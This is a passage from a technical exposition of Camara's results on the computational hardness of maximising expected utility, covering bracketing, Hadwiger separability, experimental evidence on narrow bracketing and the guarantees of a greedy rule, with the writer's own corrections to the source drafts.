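Lemma 2 covers objectives for which the left side is larger for some a, b and x₃, x₄, …, such as the square of the total. Its proof reduces MAX 2-SAT to maximising the objective, using a general version of the three sub-slices. We label the two amounts so that b has the higher value of u(·, ·, x₃, …). In each sub-slice, a lottery pays b if it fits the pattern and a otherwise. For variables not in the clause, the payoffs are x₃, x₄ and so on, whichever lottery the agent picks.

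Camara adjusts the widths of the sub-slices instead of a payment. If the "both" sub-slice fills the whole slice, a clause with two true parts is worth more than a clause with one. If the "both" sub-slice has no width, the clause with two true parts is worth less. The two values change continuously with the width, so they are equal at some width in between. For the square of the total, this happens when the "both" sub-slice takes a quarter of the slice and the other two take three-eighths each. A clause is then worth 1.75 if it holds and 0.75 if it fails. The right width depends only on the objective, so the same width works for every list of clauses.

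The method fails if u(a, a, x₃, …) and u(b, b, x₃, …) are equal, because a clause with two true parts would then give the same utility as one with none. Camara handles this case with four sub-slices. The two can't be equal if the agent always prefers more to less.

Lemma 3 covers objectives for which the right side is larger, such as the square root of the total. If the payments stayed the same and the objective always rises, then at every width a clause with two true parts would be worth more than a clause with one, so no width would make them equal. Camara therefore swaps a and b, so that a lottery that fits the pattern gets the lower payment. At the right width, every clause that holds is worth the same low amount and every clause that fails is worth more, so an agent that maximises its payoff makes as many clauses fail as it can.

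This solves MIN 2-SAT, the problem of choosing truth values so that as few clauses as possible hold. Kohli and colleagues showed in 1994 that MIN 2-SAT has no polynomial-time solution either, unless P = NP. If the objective is the square root of the total and payments are 0 and 1, the "both" sub-slice takes up about 23 per cent of the slice. A clause is then worth about 0.77 if it holds and 1.09 if it fails.

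Lemma 3 also covers the largest-component objective, even though we reduced MAX 2-SAT to it directly. The direct reduction worked because the shopper values two payments of 1 no more than a single payment of 1. With the original payments, the two kinds of true clause pay the same when the "both" sub-slice fills the whole slice, which is exactly the construction with undivided slices.

### What this means for an investor

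The lemmas give the main part of Theorem 1. In Camara's 2023 summary, the result is that maximising expected utility for a symmetric objective takes polynomial time if the objective is additively separable and is NP-hard if it is not. Even a small departure from additive separability makes the problem NP-hard. The polynomial-time case assumes that the agent faces product menus and can compute the objective quickly. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent can maximise each term on its own list and ignore any dependence between the lotteries.

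Suppose that an investor cares only about her total income, so that her objective is f(x₁ + x₂ + …) for some continuous function f. If r is her income from the other assets, the equation in Lemma 1 becomes

f(2a + r) + f(2b + r) = 2f(a + b + r).

So the value of f halfway between two totals must equal the average of its values at those totals. A continuous function with this property everywhere is a straight line. The investor's objective is therefore additively separable only if f is linear, meaning she is risk-neutral and values a gamble over her total income at its average. If she is at all risk-averse or risk-loving, maximising her expected utility is NP-hard.

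This includes many objectives that economists use. For example, the insurer in the 2020 draft wants to maximise the expected logarithm of a constant plus its total receipts, which is also NP-hard. An insurer can have a non-linear objective even if it doesn't dislike risk as such. Camara mentions non-linear taxes, debts, managers' incentives and the costs of bankruptcy as possible reasons.

Economists often consider risk neutrality a strong assumption. Camara argues that, for someone who cares only about total income, the assumption that needs defending is that she maximises expected utility without being risk-neutral. One possible defence is that she only faces menus on which maximising is easy. The reductions do rely on rather elaborate menus, because each clause needs its own slice of the random draw, so the number of slices grows with the number of clauses. In the 2020 draft, Camara leaves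 open whether the results would hold if the number of possible states of the world were fixed.

NP-hardness also applies only to finding the very best combination, and for some objectives a simple rule comes close. Suppose that the investor's objective is

f(z) = 0.99z + 0.01z/(1 + z),

where z is her total income. This function is slightly curved, so maximising its expected value is NP-hard. But it always lies between 99 and 100 per cent of z. If she ignores the curvature and picks the lottery with the highest average from each list, she is certain to get at least 99 per cent of the best available payoff.

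## What a fast agent that obeys the axioms must do

An investor who cares only about her total income, and is not risk-neutral, cannot maximise her true objective on every product menu in polynomial time unless P = NP. If she also wants to obey the axioms, she has to maximise some other function that she can maximise quickly, which leaves her few options.

### When the decisions are interchangeable

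Suppose relabelling the assets would not change the investor's choices. If her rule is also tractable and obeys the axioms, and P ≠ NP, then Camara's Theorem 1 implies that her revealed utility must be additively separable. The reductions in the previous section work for any function an agent maximises, whether or not the agent cares about it.

The function must also be quick to compute, at least approximately. We can measure how highly an agent values an outcome by offering it a choice between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. If we halve the remaining range of p after each answer, we can find the point of indifference to within about 0.001 in ten offers. A fast agent answers each offer quickly, so the procedure is quick.

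An additively separable utility function corresponds to narrow bracketing, which Camara defines by the condition that the choice from each list depends only on that list. Proposition 1 states that an axiom-abiding rule is narrowly bracketed exactly when its revealed utility is additively separable. We have already seen that an agent with such a function can treat each list separately. To see why the converse holds, suppose that u is not a sum because the agent prefers two components to move together:

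u(a, a) + u(b, b) > u(a, b) + u(b, a).

The first decision is between "a on heads, b on tails" and "b on heads, a on tails". If the second decision offers only one of these options, the agent picks the same option in the first decision so that the components match. Its first choice therefore depends on what the second decision offers, so the agent is not bracketing narrowly.

By Theorem 1, if the investor is fast, obeys the axioms and treats her assets alike, an observer could reproduce all her choices from product menus by looking at one list at a time. The theorem doesn't restrict how she arrives at those choices, so she may still think carefully about how her assets fit together.

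The axioms also impose this restriction on menus where maximising would be easy. If the investor is offered just two complete portfolios, she has time to choose the one with the higher expected square root of total income. But if she always chose between pairs this way, she would reveal the square root of total income as her utility function, and the axioms would then require her to maximise its expectation on product menus too, which she can't do in time. She therefore has to use an additively separable function even to compare two portfolios. This can make her act as if a euro in one account were worth more than a euro in another, like the investor with two accounts in the first section.

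### Brackets of related decisions

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for income from different assets, but not for different goods. A shopper may care how much milk she has with her cereal but not how many napkins she has with it. Camara describes a shopper who sorts eight products into four brackets: cereal, milk and jam; napkins; beef and chicken; apples and oranges. Her revealed utility is a sum of one term for each bracket. She considers how products interact within a bracket but ignores any interactions between brackets.

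If each product comes with two options, the shopper has 8 combinations to check in the breakfast bracket, 2 for napkins, 4 for meat and 4 for fruit. That makes 18 in total, compared with 256 if she checked every combination of all eight products. She can therefore maximise her utility function quickly even though it is not additively separable.

The brackets can grow with the number of products, n, provided they grow slowly. With two options for each product, a bracket of b products has 2ᵇ combinations. If no bracket contains more than log₂ n products, none has more than n combinations. A store with 1,024 products could have brackets of ten products, with 1,024 combinations in each. If the brackets grew in proportion to n, the shopper would need exponential time.

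This calculation assumes that each product has a fixed number of options. With k options per product, a bracket of log₂ n products has n^(log₂ k) combinations. If k grows with n, this number outgrows every fixed power of n, so the brackets have to be smaller.

### Choosing a city first, or last

Some decisions affect almost everything else. In another of Camara's examples, a consumer has to choose where to live and which of many products to buy. She gets more use out of petrol in Los Angeles and out of snow boots in Chicago. The products don't interact directly, but each interacts with the city, so her revealed utility is

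u(x) = u₂(x₁, x₂) + u₃(x₁, x₃) + u₄(x₁, x₄) + …,

where x₁ stands for the city.

Suppose she has to choose a city, a means of transport and one item of clothing, and she values the options as follows.

| Option | Value in Los Angeles | Value in Chicago |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car | 7 | 3 |
| Rail pass | 2 | 5 |
| Swimsuit | 3 | 1 |
| Snow boots | 0 | 4 |

In Los Angeles she would take the car and the swimsuit, for a total of 10. In Chicago she would take the rail pass and the boots, for a total of 9, so she moves to Los Angeles. If no car is available, Los Angeles is worth 5, so she moves to Chicago and takes the boots. Removing the car from one list changes what she chooses from another, so she is not a narrow bracketer.

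She can still choose quickly by making a plan for each city before comparing the cities. With two cities and 300 products, each with two options, she evaluates 1,200 pairs of a city and an option. For each city, she then adds up the best value for each product, and she picks the city with the higher total. Checking every combination would take 2³⁰¹ evaluations.

In the general method, which Camara calls dynamic bracketing, the agent goes through the decisions in a fixed order. At each one, it records the best option for every combination of options in the later decisions that affect it, directly or through earlier plans. When it reaches one of those later decisions, it uses the recorded plans to work out how each option would affect the decisions it has already considered. Once it has considered every decision, the plans no longer depend on any open decision, so together they give a complete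 choice.

The bracket at each step contains the current decision and the later decisions its plan depends on. Earlier decisions don't count towards the bracket's size, because the agent has already planned them. If each decision has k options and the bracket has size b, the agent compares about kᵇ combinations. It repeats this for each of the n decisions, so the running time is exponential in b but not in n.

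The order of the decisions therefore matters. When the consumer plans her purchases first, each bracket contains at most two decisions, a product and the city. If she started with the city, she would have to record the best city for every combination of 300 products.

### Measuring how decisions interact

To cover all such cases, Camara draws a graph for each utility function u and number of decisions n. Each decision is a node, and an edge joins two decisions if they interact. Decisions i and j do not interact if u can be written as

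u(x) = g(xᵢ, other components) + h(xⱼ, other components).

Neither term contains both xᵢ and xⱼ, but each may contain any of the other variables. The clothing and transport decisions pass this test because the consumer can add up their values once the city is fixed. The inseparability graph, Gₙ(u), joins each pair that fails the test. For the city example, it is a star with the city in the middle. For the groceries, if all the products within a bracket interact, it is a triangle, two separate pairs and a single node for the napkins.

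Next, we measure how densely the graph is connected. A minor of a graph is any graph we can reach by repeatedly deleting nodes or merging two nodes that share an edge into one node that keeps the edges of both. A graph is complete if every two of its nodes share an edge. The Hadwiger number of a graph is the number of nodes in its largest complete minor.

For example, four decisions joined in a ring contain no triangle, but merging two neighbours leaves three nodes that are all joined to each other, so the Hadwiger number is 3. Merging captures indirect interactions, in which one decision affects another through a third.

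The grocery graph also has Hadwiger number 3, because it contains a triangle. Camara's draft gives a Hadwiger number of 1 for the star and 0 for a graph without edges. Under the draft's own definition, given above, the correct values are 2 and 1, because two joined nodes form a complete graph and so does a single node. The error doesn't affect the results, which depend only on how fast the number grows.

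A utility function is Hadwiger separable if the Hadwiger number of Gₙ(u) grows no faster than a constant times log n. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the limit is about 10 for a thousand decisions and 20 for a million.

A symmetric function meets this condition only if it is additively separable. If any two decisions interact, symmetry implies that every pair does, so the graph is complete and its Hadwiger number is n. If no two interact, the function is additively separable. The square root of total income, for example, is not Hadwiger separable.

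### Why interactions have to be sparse

Theorem 2 drops the symmetry assumption. If the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis is true and an axiom-abiding rule is at least weakly tractable, the rule's revealed utility must be Hadwiger separable.

The proof again uses MAX 2-SAT, now with as many variables as the Hadwiger number. Each variable gets one node of the largest complete minor. If that node stands for several merged decisions, clauses with large weights can make those decisions agree. Every two nodes of the minor share an edge, so for any clause there is a pair of interacting decisions that can encode it. An agent that maximises u therefore solves this MAX 2-SAT problem.

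Finding the minor could take a long time, but the minor depends only on u and n, so it can go into the agent's prepared notes. The proof therefore needs a conjecture about programs with advice.

The table shows how many decisions it takes to encode a formula with v variables and which conjecture would be false if an agent could maximise u quickly.

| Hadwiger number for n decisions | Decisions needed for v variables | Conjecture that would be false |
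|---|---:|---|
| n | v | NP ⊄ P/poly |
| √n | v² | NP ⊄ P/poly |
| (log₂ n)² | 2 to the power √v | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis |
| log₂ n | 2ᵛ | Neither |

In the last row, writing down the menu takes as long as trying every assignment of truth values, so a fast agent would reveal nothing new about hard problems. In the third row, the menu is long but much shorter than the list of assignments, so a fast agent would solve MAX 2-SAT in subexponential time, and a further reduction would do the same for 3-SAT. This step needs a version of the hypothesis that also allows the advice to grow subexponentially, because the advice must describe a graph whose number of nodes grows at that rate.

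Refuting the exponential time hypothesis would undermine the third row but not the first two. Under the weaker conjecture, the Hadwiger number of a fast agent that obeys the axioms still could not grow like any power of n.

### Sparse interactions are not always enough

Camara also claims a converse in Theorem 3, that if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and quick to compute, an agent with prepared notes can maximise expected utility on product menus in polynomial time. The proof gives an algorithm, a form of dynamic bracketing, so it needs no conjecture. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 would mean that the fast agents that obey the axioms are exactly those whose choices look like dynamic bracketing with brackets no larger than a constant times log n.

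Theorem 3 appears to be false as stated. The following counterexample is an inference from standard facts about graphs, not a published criticism. Suppose the decisions are arranged in a flat square grid and each interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Let u(x) be the sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all neighbouring pairs. The inseparability graph is then the grid itself, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Such a graph never has a complete minor with more than four nodes, so the Hadwiger number is at most 4 however large the grid becomes. The function is therefore Hadwiger separable, and it is easy to compute.

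But maximising its expected value is NP-hard. Suppose each decision has two options, "in" and "out", and we reserve a slice of the random draw for a pair of neighbours, i and j. In that slice, one option of each neighbour yields 1 and the other yields 0, and all other decisions yield 0. The product xᵢ · xⱼ is then 1 for exactly one of the four combinations. With several slices of different widths, we can give the four combinations any values we like, separately for every pair of neighbours.

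This is enough to encode an NP-hard problem. Given a network drawn without crossing lines, in which each point has at most three connections, the task is to select as many points as possible without selecting two that are connected. We can lay the network out on the grid, use chains of squares to carry whether a point is selected to the points connected to it, and reward the agent for each selected point. High payoffs for agreement keep the squares in a chain consistent. If an agent could maximise u quickly, even with prepared notes, NP ⊄ P/poly would be false.

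Dynamic bracketing produces brackets that are too large on the grid. If the agent works across a grid of 100 by 100 decisions column by column, its plans have to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of options in a column. Each column contains 100 decisions, while log₂ of the total number of decisions, 10,000, is only about 13.

The proof of Theorem 3 bounds the size of the brackets incorrectly. It merges decisions that the agent has already considered into those it has not, and assumes that any two remaining decisions connected through earlier ones end up sharing an edge. Suppose one earlier decision connects three later ones. Merging it into the first joins the first to the other two, but not those two to each other. The proof therefore undercounts the decisions on which a plan can depend. Camara notes that existing algorithms of this kind assume a stronger form of sparsity, low treewidth, which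 a grid doesn't have.

Under the conjecture, Hadwiger separability is thus necessary for an axiom-abiding agent to be fast, but not sufficient. There is also no longer a proof that every fast axiom-abiding agent brackets dynamically, except in the symmetric case, where Theorem 1 establishes narrow bracketing directly. None of this weakens the case for a rationality gap, which relies only on the limits on what fast axiom-abiding agents can do.

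### Experiments on bracketing

People do bracket narrowly. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to consider a pair of hypothetical decisions together and make a choice in each:

- a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 (B);
- a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 (D).

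A and D were chosen by 73 per cent of people, and B and C by only 3 per cent. Yet A and D give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. B and C are better by $10 either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, nobody chose A and D.

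Whether people who chose A and D violated the expected utility axioms depends on what we count as an outcome. If an outcome is the total amount of money, no one who prefers more money to less can choose A and D while maximising expected utility. But in Camara's model, an outcome is a list with one entry for each decision. Suppose someone values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size, and adds up the values from the two decisions. She picks A because she values it at 15.5 and B at 7.9, and she picks D because she values it at −23.7 and C at −27.4. Her utility function is additively separable and her choices satisfy all four axioms, even though she gives up $10 for certain.

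Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that this kind of mistake is hard to avoid. They considered someone who cares about total income and faces independent gambles. If she brackets narrowly, then from at least some menus she will choose a combination that is worse than another available one by any standard that prefers more money. The exception is if she has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that her attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money she already has. Camara reports that many people in their experiments bracketed narrowly enough to choose such combinations.

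The exception disappears in Camara's setting. With constant absolute risk aversion, utility can take the form −e^(−r × total), where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. When gambles are independent, expected utility factors into one term per gamble, so she can judge each gamble separately. This no longer works for gambles that depend on the same random draw, which Camara's menus allow.

People bracket broadly when they consider all their decisions together, and narrowly when they consider each one separately. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that an experiment cannot distinguish the two from a person's choices if and only if the person's preferences are additive, meaning that they fit a utility function with U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y) for all bundles X and Y. Earlier experiments could show that people failed to bracket broadly, but they did not test whether each person bracketed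 narrowly instead.

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) tests for narrow and broad bracketing in an experiment. Each participant made five decisions, each with one or two parts, and only the total across the parts counted. One group invested in risky assets, another divided money between two strangers, and a third shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Some parts appeared in more than one decision. A narrow bracketer makes the same choice in such a part each time, while a broad bracketer takes into account the other part of the decision.

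Ellis and Freeman classified participants by their number of errors and the precision of each model's predictions. Depending on the experiment, they classified 68 to 78 per cent as narrow bracketers, 6 to 13 per cent as broad bracketers, and 3 to 9 per cent as in between. When choices had to fit a model without any errors, 40 to 43 per cent of participants fitted only narrow bracketing and 0 to 15 per cent only broad bracketing, so a large share fitted neither.

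In one part of a decision about strangers, the narrow bracketers divided $16 almost evenly, giving $7.75 and $8.25 on average, while the broad bracketers all gave $14 to the first stranger and $2 to the second. In the other part, the broad bracketers gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so both ended up with $14. Averaged over all participants, the $16 was split into $6.80 for one stranger and $9.20 for the other, which makes the participants look indifferent to fairness.

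In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions. Lack of computing time is unlikely to explain the difference, since combining the two parts required only addition. Theorems 1 and 2 concern what happens as the number of decisions grows, and tractability does not limit choices from a fixed, finite set of menus.

Inattention explains only part of the result. When Ellis and Freeman encouraged people in online follow-ups to look at both parts, more of them did, but the share of broad bracketers hardly changed. In one version of the risk experiment, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to bracket broadly. A similar share in the shopping experiment used a calculator to value bundles they could get only by combining the two parts.

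*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about work. Bracketing changed people's willingness to do extra tasks by 13 to 28 per cent, in a setting so simple that saving mental effort could not justify bracketing. These experiments therefore don't show that people bracket for the reason Camara proposes. People may have developed the habit for larger problems and carried it over to small ones, but the experiments don't test this.

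They also don't show that people gain by violating the axioms. A participant fits the narrow model if some increasing utility function explains her choices when we treat every part as a separate decision. Adding up that function over the parts gives an additively separable function that explains all her choices at once. In the risk experiment, fitting the model is a weaker condition than satisfying expected utility, because the test allows any increasing function of the assets' payoffs and so doesn't check independence. Such a function can explain the choices of the shoppers who lost $1.34. Evidence of a beneficial violation would have to come from people whose choices fit no such function and who did better as a result.

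Some forms of bracketing do violate the axioms. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, derives narrow bracketing from a weaker independence axiom and an assumption that people neglect correlation. For example, suppose an agent ranks lotteries by multiplying the average income from one asset by the average income from another. It values a sure (0.5, 0.5) and a sure (1, 0.25) equally, at 0.25. A coin toss between them has averages of 0.75 and 0.375, whose product is about 0.28, so the agent prefers the coin toss to either, which violates independence. But on a product menu the agent takes the highest average from each list, as a risk-neutral narrow bracketer would. To detect the violation, an experimenter would also have to offer choices between complete lotteries.

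## How much such an agent can lose

An investor who judges each asset separately ignores whether her gains arrive together or one at a time. If her true objective is the square root of her total income, this difference matters a great deal. A hundred payments of 1 are worth 10 to her if they arrive together, but 1 each if they arrive one at a time. In Lemma 13, Camara builds a menu around this difference to prove that the share of the best payoff guaranteed by any fast rule that obeys the axioms shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows.

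### A menu with d + 2 slices

The menu contains d decisions, and we divide the random draw into d + 2 slices of equal width. Each decision offers two lotteries:

- The "good" lottery pays 1 in a slice of its own, so the good lotteries for two different decisions never pay at the same time.
- The "bad" lottery pays 1 in the last two slices, which are the same for every decision.

Taken alone, the bad lottery looks better because it pays the same amount twice as often. Suppose the agent's revealed utility is additively separable, with a term uᵢ for decision i. The bad lottery is then worth more to the agent than the good one by

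(uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0)) / (d + 2),

which is positive as long as the agent prefers 1 to 0. It therefore picks the bad lottery in every decision. A more cautious uᵢ would make no difference, since each lottery pays only 0 or 1 and the shape of uᵢ between those amounts never matters.

Suppose d = 100 and the true objective is the square root of the total. If the investor picks every bad lottery, she gets 100 in two of the 102 slices and nothing in the rest, so her payoff is 2 × 10/102, or about 0.196. If she picks every good lottery, she gets 1 in each of a hundred slices, for a payoff of 100/102, or about 0.980.

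The agent does best with one bad lottery and 99 good ones, which the greedy rule also picks. She gets 1 in every slice but one, for a payoff of 101/102. With a second bad lottery, she would lose 1 in another slice and gain only 0.41 in each of the last two, where the total would rise from 1 to 2. If she picks all the bad lotteries, she gets 20/101 of the best payoff, or about 19.8 per cent.

For any d, the share is 2√d/(d + 1), which is close to 2/√d when d is large. Multiplying the number of decisions by a hundred therefore divides the share by about ten.

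| Decisions (d) | All bad | All good | Best combination | Share earned by picking all bad |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 19.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 2.0% |

With 100 decisions, the investor who picks all the bad lotteries has an average income of 1.96, about twice what the good lotteries would give her. But she gets it as a 2 per cent chance of 100, and to someone with her objective that gamble is worth a sure income of only about 0.04. The best combination is worth about 0.98, so measured in sure income she keeps about 4 per cent of what she could have had.

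The investor could find the best combination on this menu with a few lines of arithmetic. But, as when she compared two complete portfolios, she can't act on the result, because the axioms require her to use the same utility function on every menu.

The argument also works if each bad lottery pays in a stretch only slightly wider than one slice, because the agent would still prefer it. Picking all the bad lotteries would then earn a share of about 1/√d, half as much as with two slices. Lemma 13 is therefore an upper limit on what the agent can guarantee, and other menus may be worse for the agent.

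### Other true objectives

The same calculation works for other objectives. Camara assumes that the true objective is symmetric and always rises when a component rises. Picking all the bad lotteries then earns at most

2 · ū(1, …, 1) / (d · ū(1, 0, …, 0))

of the best payoff, where the numerator contains d ones. The formula compares all bad with all good, and since the best combination is at least as good as all good, the true share can only be lower.

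The share given by the formula tends to zero as d grows if d payments of 1 received together are worth much less than d times the value of one payment. Camara's condition, ε-sublinearity, is that their joint value grows no faster than d^(1 − ε). The share then shrinks at least as fast as d^(−ε), up to a constant. For a square-root utility function, ε is one half.

### Agents that consider some decisions together

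So far we have assumed that the agent is a narrow bracketer. We don't need this assumption if the agent treats its decisions as interchangeable, because by Theorem 1 a fast agent of this kind has an additively separable revealed utility unless P = NP. We can then use all n decisions in the menu, so d = n.

A fast agent that treats its decisions differently can take some interactions into account, and the menu has to avoid those interactions. Suppose an investor sorts 1,024 assets into 102 brackets of ten and one of four, then maximises the sum of the square roots of her income from each bracket. This satisfies the axioms, and the brackets are small enough for her to search quickly.

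If we build the menu from all 1,024 assets, she gets about 92 per cent of the best payoff. Within each bracket she notices that the bad lotteries pay out together, so she picks one of them and takes the good lottery for the other assets. She ends up with 103 bad lotteries and 921 good ones.

But suppose we use just one asset from each bracket and offer only a payment of zero for the rest. That leaves 103 decisions that don't interact in her revealed utility, so she picks the bad lottery in all of them. Her share falls to 2√103/104, or 19.5 per cent.

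To find such decisions for any agent, Camara colours the inseparability graph, which joins every two decisions that interact in the agent's revealed utility. Joined decisions must get different colours, so decisions of the same colour never interact. If the components of all other colours are zero, changing one decision changes the agent's utility by the same amount whatever the other decisions of its colour are, so the utility function is a sum over the decisions of that colour.

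In the example, each bracket of ten needs ten colours because all its assets interact with each other, but the brackets can share the same ten. The most common colour then appears once in every bracket, 103 times in all. The consumer who chose a city and 300 products had a star-shaped graph, which needs only two colours, one for the city and one for all the products.

If a colouring uses k colours, some colour covers at least n/k of the n decisions. Camara places the menu on decisions of that colour and leaves zero as the only option in all the others. Which decisions receive the menu doesn't matter, because the true objective is symmetric.

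### Agents that prefer less

An agent can obey the axioms without preferring higher outcomes. Its revealed utility might fall when its income from some asset rises, even though its true objective rises. On the menu above, such an agent would pick the good lottery for that asset, because that lottery pays less often.

Camara therefore divides the decisions of the most common colour into those where the agent weakly prefers 1 to 0 and those where it strictly prefers 0 to 1. One of these groups contains at least half of them. If it is the first, we use the menu as before. If it is the second, we change the bad lottery so that it always pays 0. The agent prefers this to any chance of 1, so it picks the bad lottery in every decision and earns nothing. The good lotteries would have earned it a positive payoff, so its share is zero.

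Because the preference is only weak, the agent may be indifferent between 0 and 1 in some decision. It is then also indifferent between the good and bad lotteries, and the proof doesn't establish that it picks the bad one. We therefore have to judge a rule by the worst lottery it permits. Otherwise the theorem would fail trivially, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every axiom and could use the greedy rule to break its ties.

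The table applies the argument to an agent with a million decisions whose true objective is the square root of the total. The figures allow for the loss of half the decisions of the most common colour.

| Colours needed | Decisions left for the menu, at least | Share the agent can guarantee, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 25,000 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

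In the last row, every two decisions interact and the menu does no harm. An agent that maximises the square root of its total income belongs in this row. To complete the proof, we have to show that a fast agent can't belong in it.

### From computing time to colours

In the previous section, we used the Hadwiger number to measure how densely decisions interact. It is the size of the largest complete graph we can reach by deleting and merging nodes. Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that a graph never needs more colours than its Hadwiger number. Nobody has proved this in general, so Camara uses a slightly weaker bound.

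Suppose every part of the graph contains a decision with at most k neighbours in that part. We remove such a decision, then another from what is left, and so on until the graph is empty. Then we put the decisions back in reverse order, giving each a colour that none of its neighbours has. When we put a decision back, at most k of its neighbours are already there, so k + 1 colours are enough. Szekeres and Wilf proved this bound in 1968.

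The last step is to bound k. If k is large, some part of the graph consists entirely of decisions with at least k neighbours each. Kostochka showed in 1984 that a graph this dense must have a large complete minor, so k exceeds the Hadwiger number by at most a factor that grows more slowly than a logarithm.

For a fast agent that obeys the axioms, the Hadwiger number must be at most a constant times log n (Theorem 2). The number of colours is then also roughly log n, so the menu can use about n/log n decisions. If the true objective is ε-sublinear, the agent's share shrinks like n^(−ε), apart from logarithmic factors (Lemma 13).

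### Which conjecture the proof needs

Lemma 13 assumes only NP ⊄ P/poly, the conjecture that no fast program solves 3-SAT even with prepared notes of polynomial size. But its printed proof relies on Theorem 2, which assumes the stronger non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, so the proof doesn't establish the lemma from its stated assumption. Camara's 2023 summary still states the resulting trilemma under the weaker conjecture.

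Corollary 1 of the 2021 draft can replace Theorem 2. As mentioned in the previous section, it shows that under the weaker conjecture the Hadwiger number can't grow like a fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Camara uses the same approach in the 2020 draft, deriving the gap from a number of colours that grows more slowly than any power of n.

The corollary excludes a Hadwiger number that stays above n^0.01 at *every* large n, but not one that rises above n^0.01 at some sizes and falls below it at others. Neither draft spells this out. To contradict the conjecture, the agent has to help with formulas of every length, and an agent whose decisions interact densely only at rare sizes might help with only some of them.

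The agent's guaranteed share still tends to zero under the weaker conjecture. That conjecture implies that the Hadwiger number is below n^0.01 for infinitely many n, and the guaranteed share tends to zero along those n. The guaranteed share also can't rise as n grows, because we can turn any menu with n decisions into one with n + 1 by adding a decision whose only option is zero. It therefore tends to zero along all n.

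The repaired proof gives a weaker rate than Lemma 13. With about n^0.01 colours, the menu can use about n^0.99 decisions, so for the square root the share shrinks roughly like n^−0.495, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of n^−0.5. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the exponent as close to −0.5 as we like, but the proof never gives exactly the rate in Lemma 13. It also gives a rate for infinitely many sizes, but not for every size. Between those sizes, we know only that the share doesn't rise.

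To get a rate at every large size, we would have to assume that no fast program with prepared notes solves 3-SAT, even if it only has to succeed at infinitely many input lengths. The printed proof of Theorem 2 also does not separate infinitely many sizes from every large size, since it rules out only a Hadwiger number that eventually stays above every multiple of log n. The exact rate in Lemma 13 would therefore need a similarly strengthened exponential time hypothesis.

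None of this affects an agent that treats its decisions as interchangeable. If the investor treats hers this way and her true objective is the square root of her total income, P ≠ NP alone implies that her guarantee is at most 2√n/(n + 1) for every number of decisions n.

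## Fast rules that break the axioms and guarantee half

The investor who picks every bad lottery overlooks that they all pay in the same two slices. To avoid this mistake, she only has to keep track of what she has already chosen. The greedy rule does this. It takes the decisions in a fixed order, counts the payments from earlier choices, and treats every later decision as if it will pay zero. Once it has chosen X*₁, …, X*ᵢ₋₁, it picks the lottery Xᵢ from the next list that maximises

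E[ū(X*₁, …, X*ᵢ₋₁, Xᵢ, 0, 0, …)].

Camara proves that for a large class of objectives this rule earns at least half of the best available payoff on every product menu, however many decisions there are. The proof needs no conjecture about hard problems. With 300 decisions and two options in each, the rule evaluates 600 lotteries instead of 2³⁰⁰.

On the menu from the previous section, with 100 decisions and 102 slices, the greedy rule leads the investor to the best combination. She picks the bad lottery in the first decision because it pays in the last two slices, while a good lottery pays in only one. A second bad lottery would add only about 0.41 in each of those two slices, which is less in total than the 1 a good lottery adds, so she picks the good lottery in the other 99 decisions. Her payoff is 101/102, or (d + 1)/(d + 2) for d decisions.

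In the 2020 draft, Camara describes the greedy rule as narrow bracketing with beliefs that shift between decisions. After the first choice, the investor acts as if the last two slices were 41 per cent as likely as before, because she has already secured something in them. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't change its probabilities this way.

### Why the greedy rule earns at least half

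The proof makes two assumptions about the true objective. It must never fall when a component rises, and it must have diminishing returns, meaning that an improvement is worth no more to an agent who already has more. Camara writes the second condition as

ū(x) − ū(x′) ≥ ū(x + x″) − ū(x′ + x″)

for all outcomes x, x′ and x″. As printed, this is too strong. If we swap x and x′, the inequality reverses, so both versions can hold only if the two sides are always equal. That would exclude the square root of total income, the draft's own example. The sum x + x″ can also leave the permitted range, since 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 1. The 2020 draft has the same problem with swapping, and Camara (2022), in *Complexity in Economic Theory*, the dissertation that includes a later version of the paper, repeats the 2021 definition unchanged.

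The proof needs the condition only when x is at least as large as x′ in every component and x″ is nonzero only in decisions that the agent has not yet reached. Both x and x′ are zero in those decisions, so the sums stay in range. Any increasing concave function of the total, such as the square root, satisfies this weaker condition.

For the proof, let OPTᵢ be the highest payoff still available to an agent that has made its first i choices greedily and can make the rest freely. OPT₀ is the best payoff on the menu, and OPTₙ is the greedy rule's payoff. Let Δᵢ be the expected payoff that the greedy choice adds in decision i. We want to show that this choice never reduces the best available payoff by more than Δᵢ.

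Suppose the agent has made i − 1 greedy choices, and the best way to continue uses lottery Y in decision i. We replace Y with the greedy choice and keep all later choices.

1. By diminishing returns, Y contributes no more alongside the later choices than it would have added when the later decisions counted as zero.
2. The greedy rule picked the lottery that added most at that point, so Y would have added at most Δᵢ.
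3. The replacement never pays less than zero, and the objective never falls when a payment rises. The agent therefore loses at most Y's whole contribution, which is at most Δᵢ.

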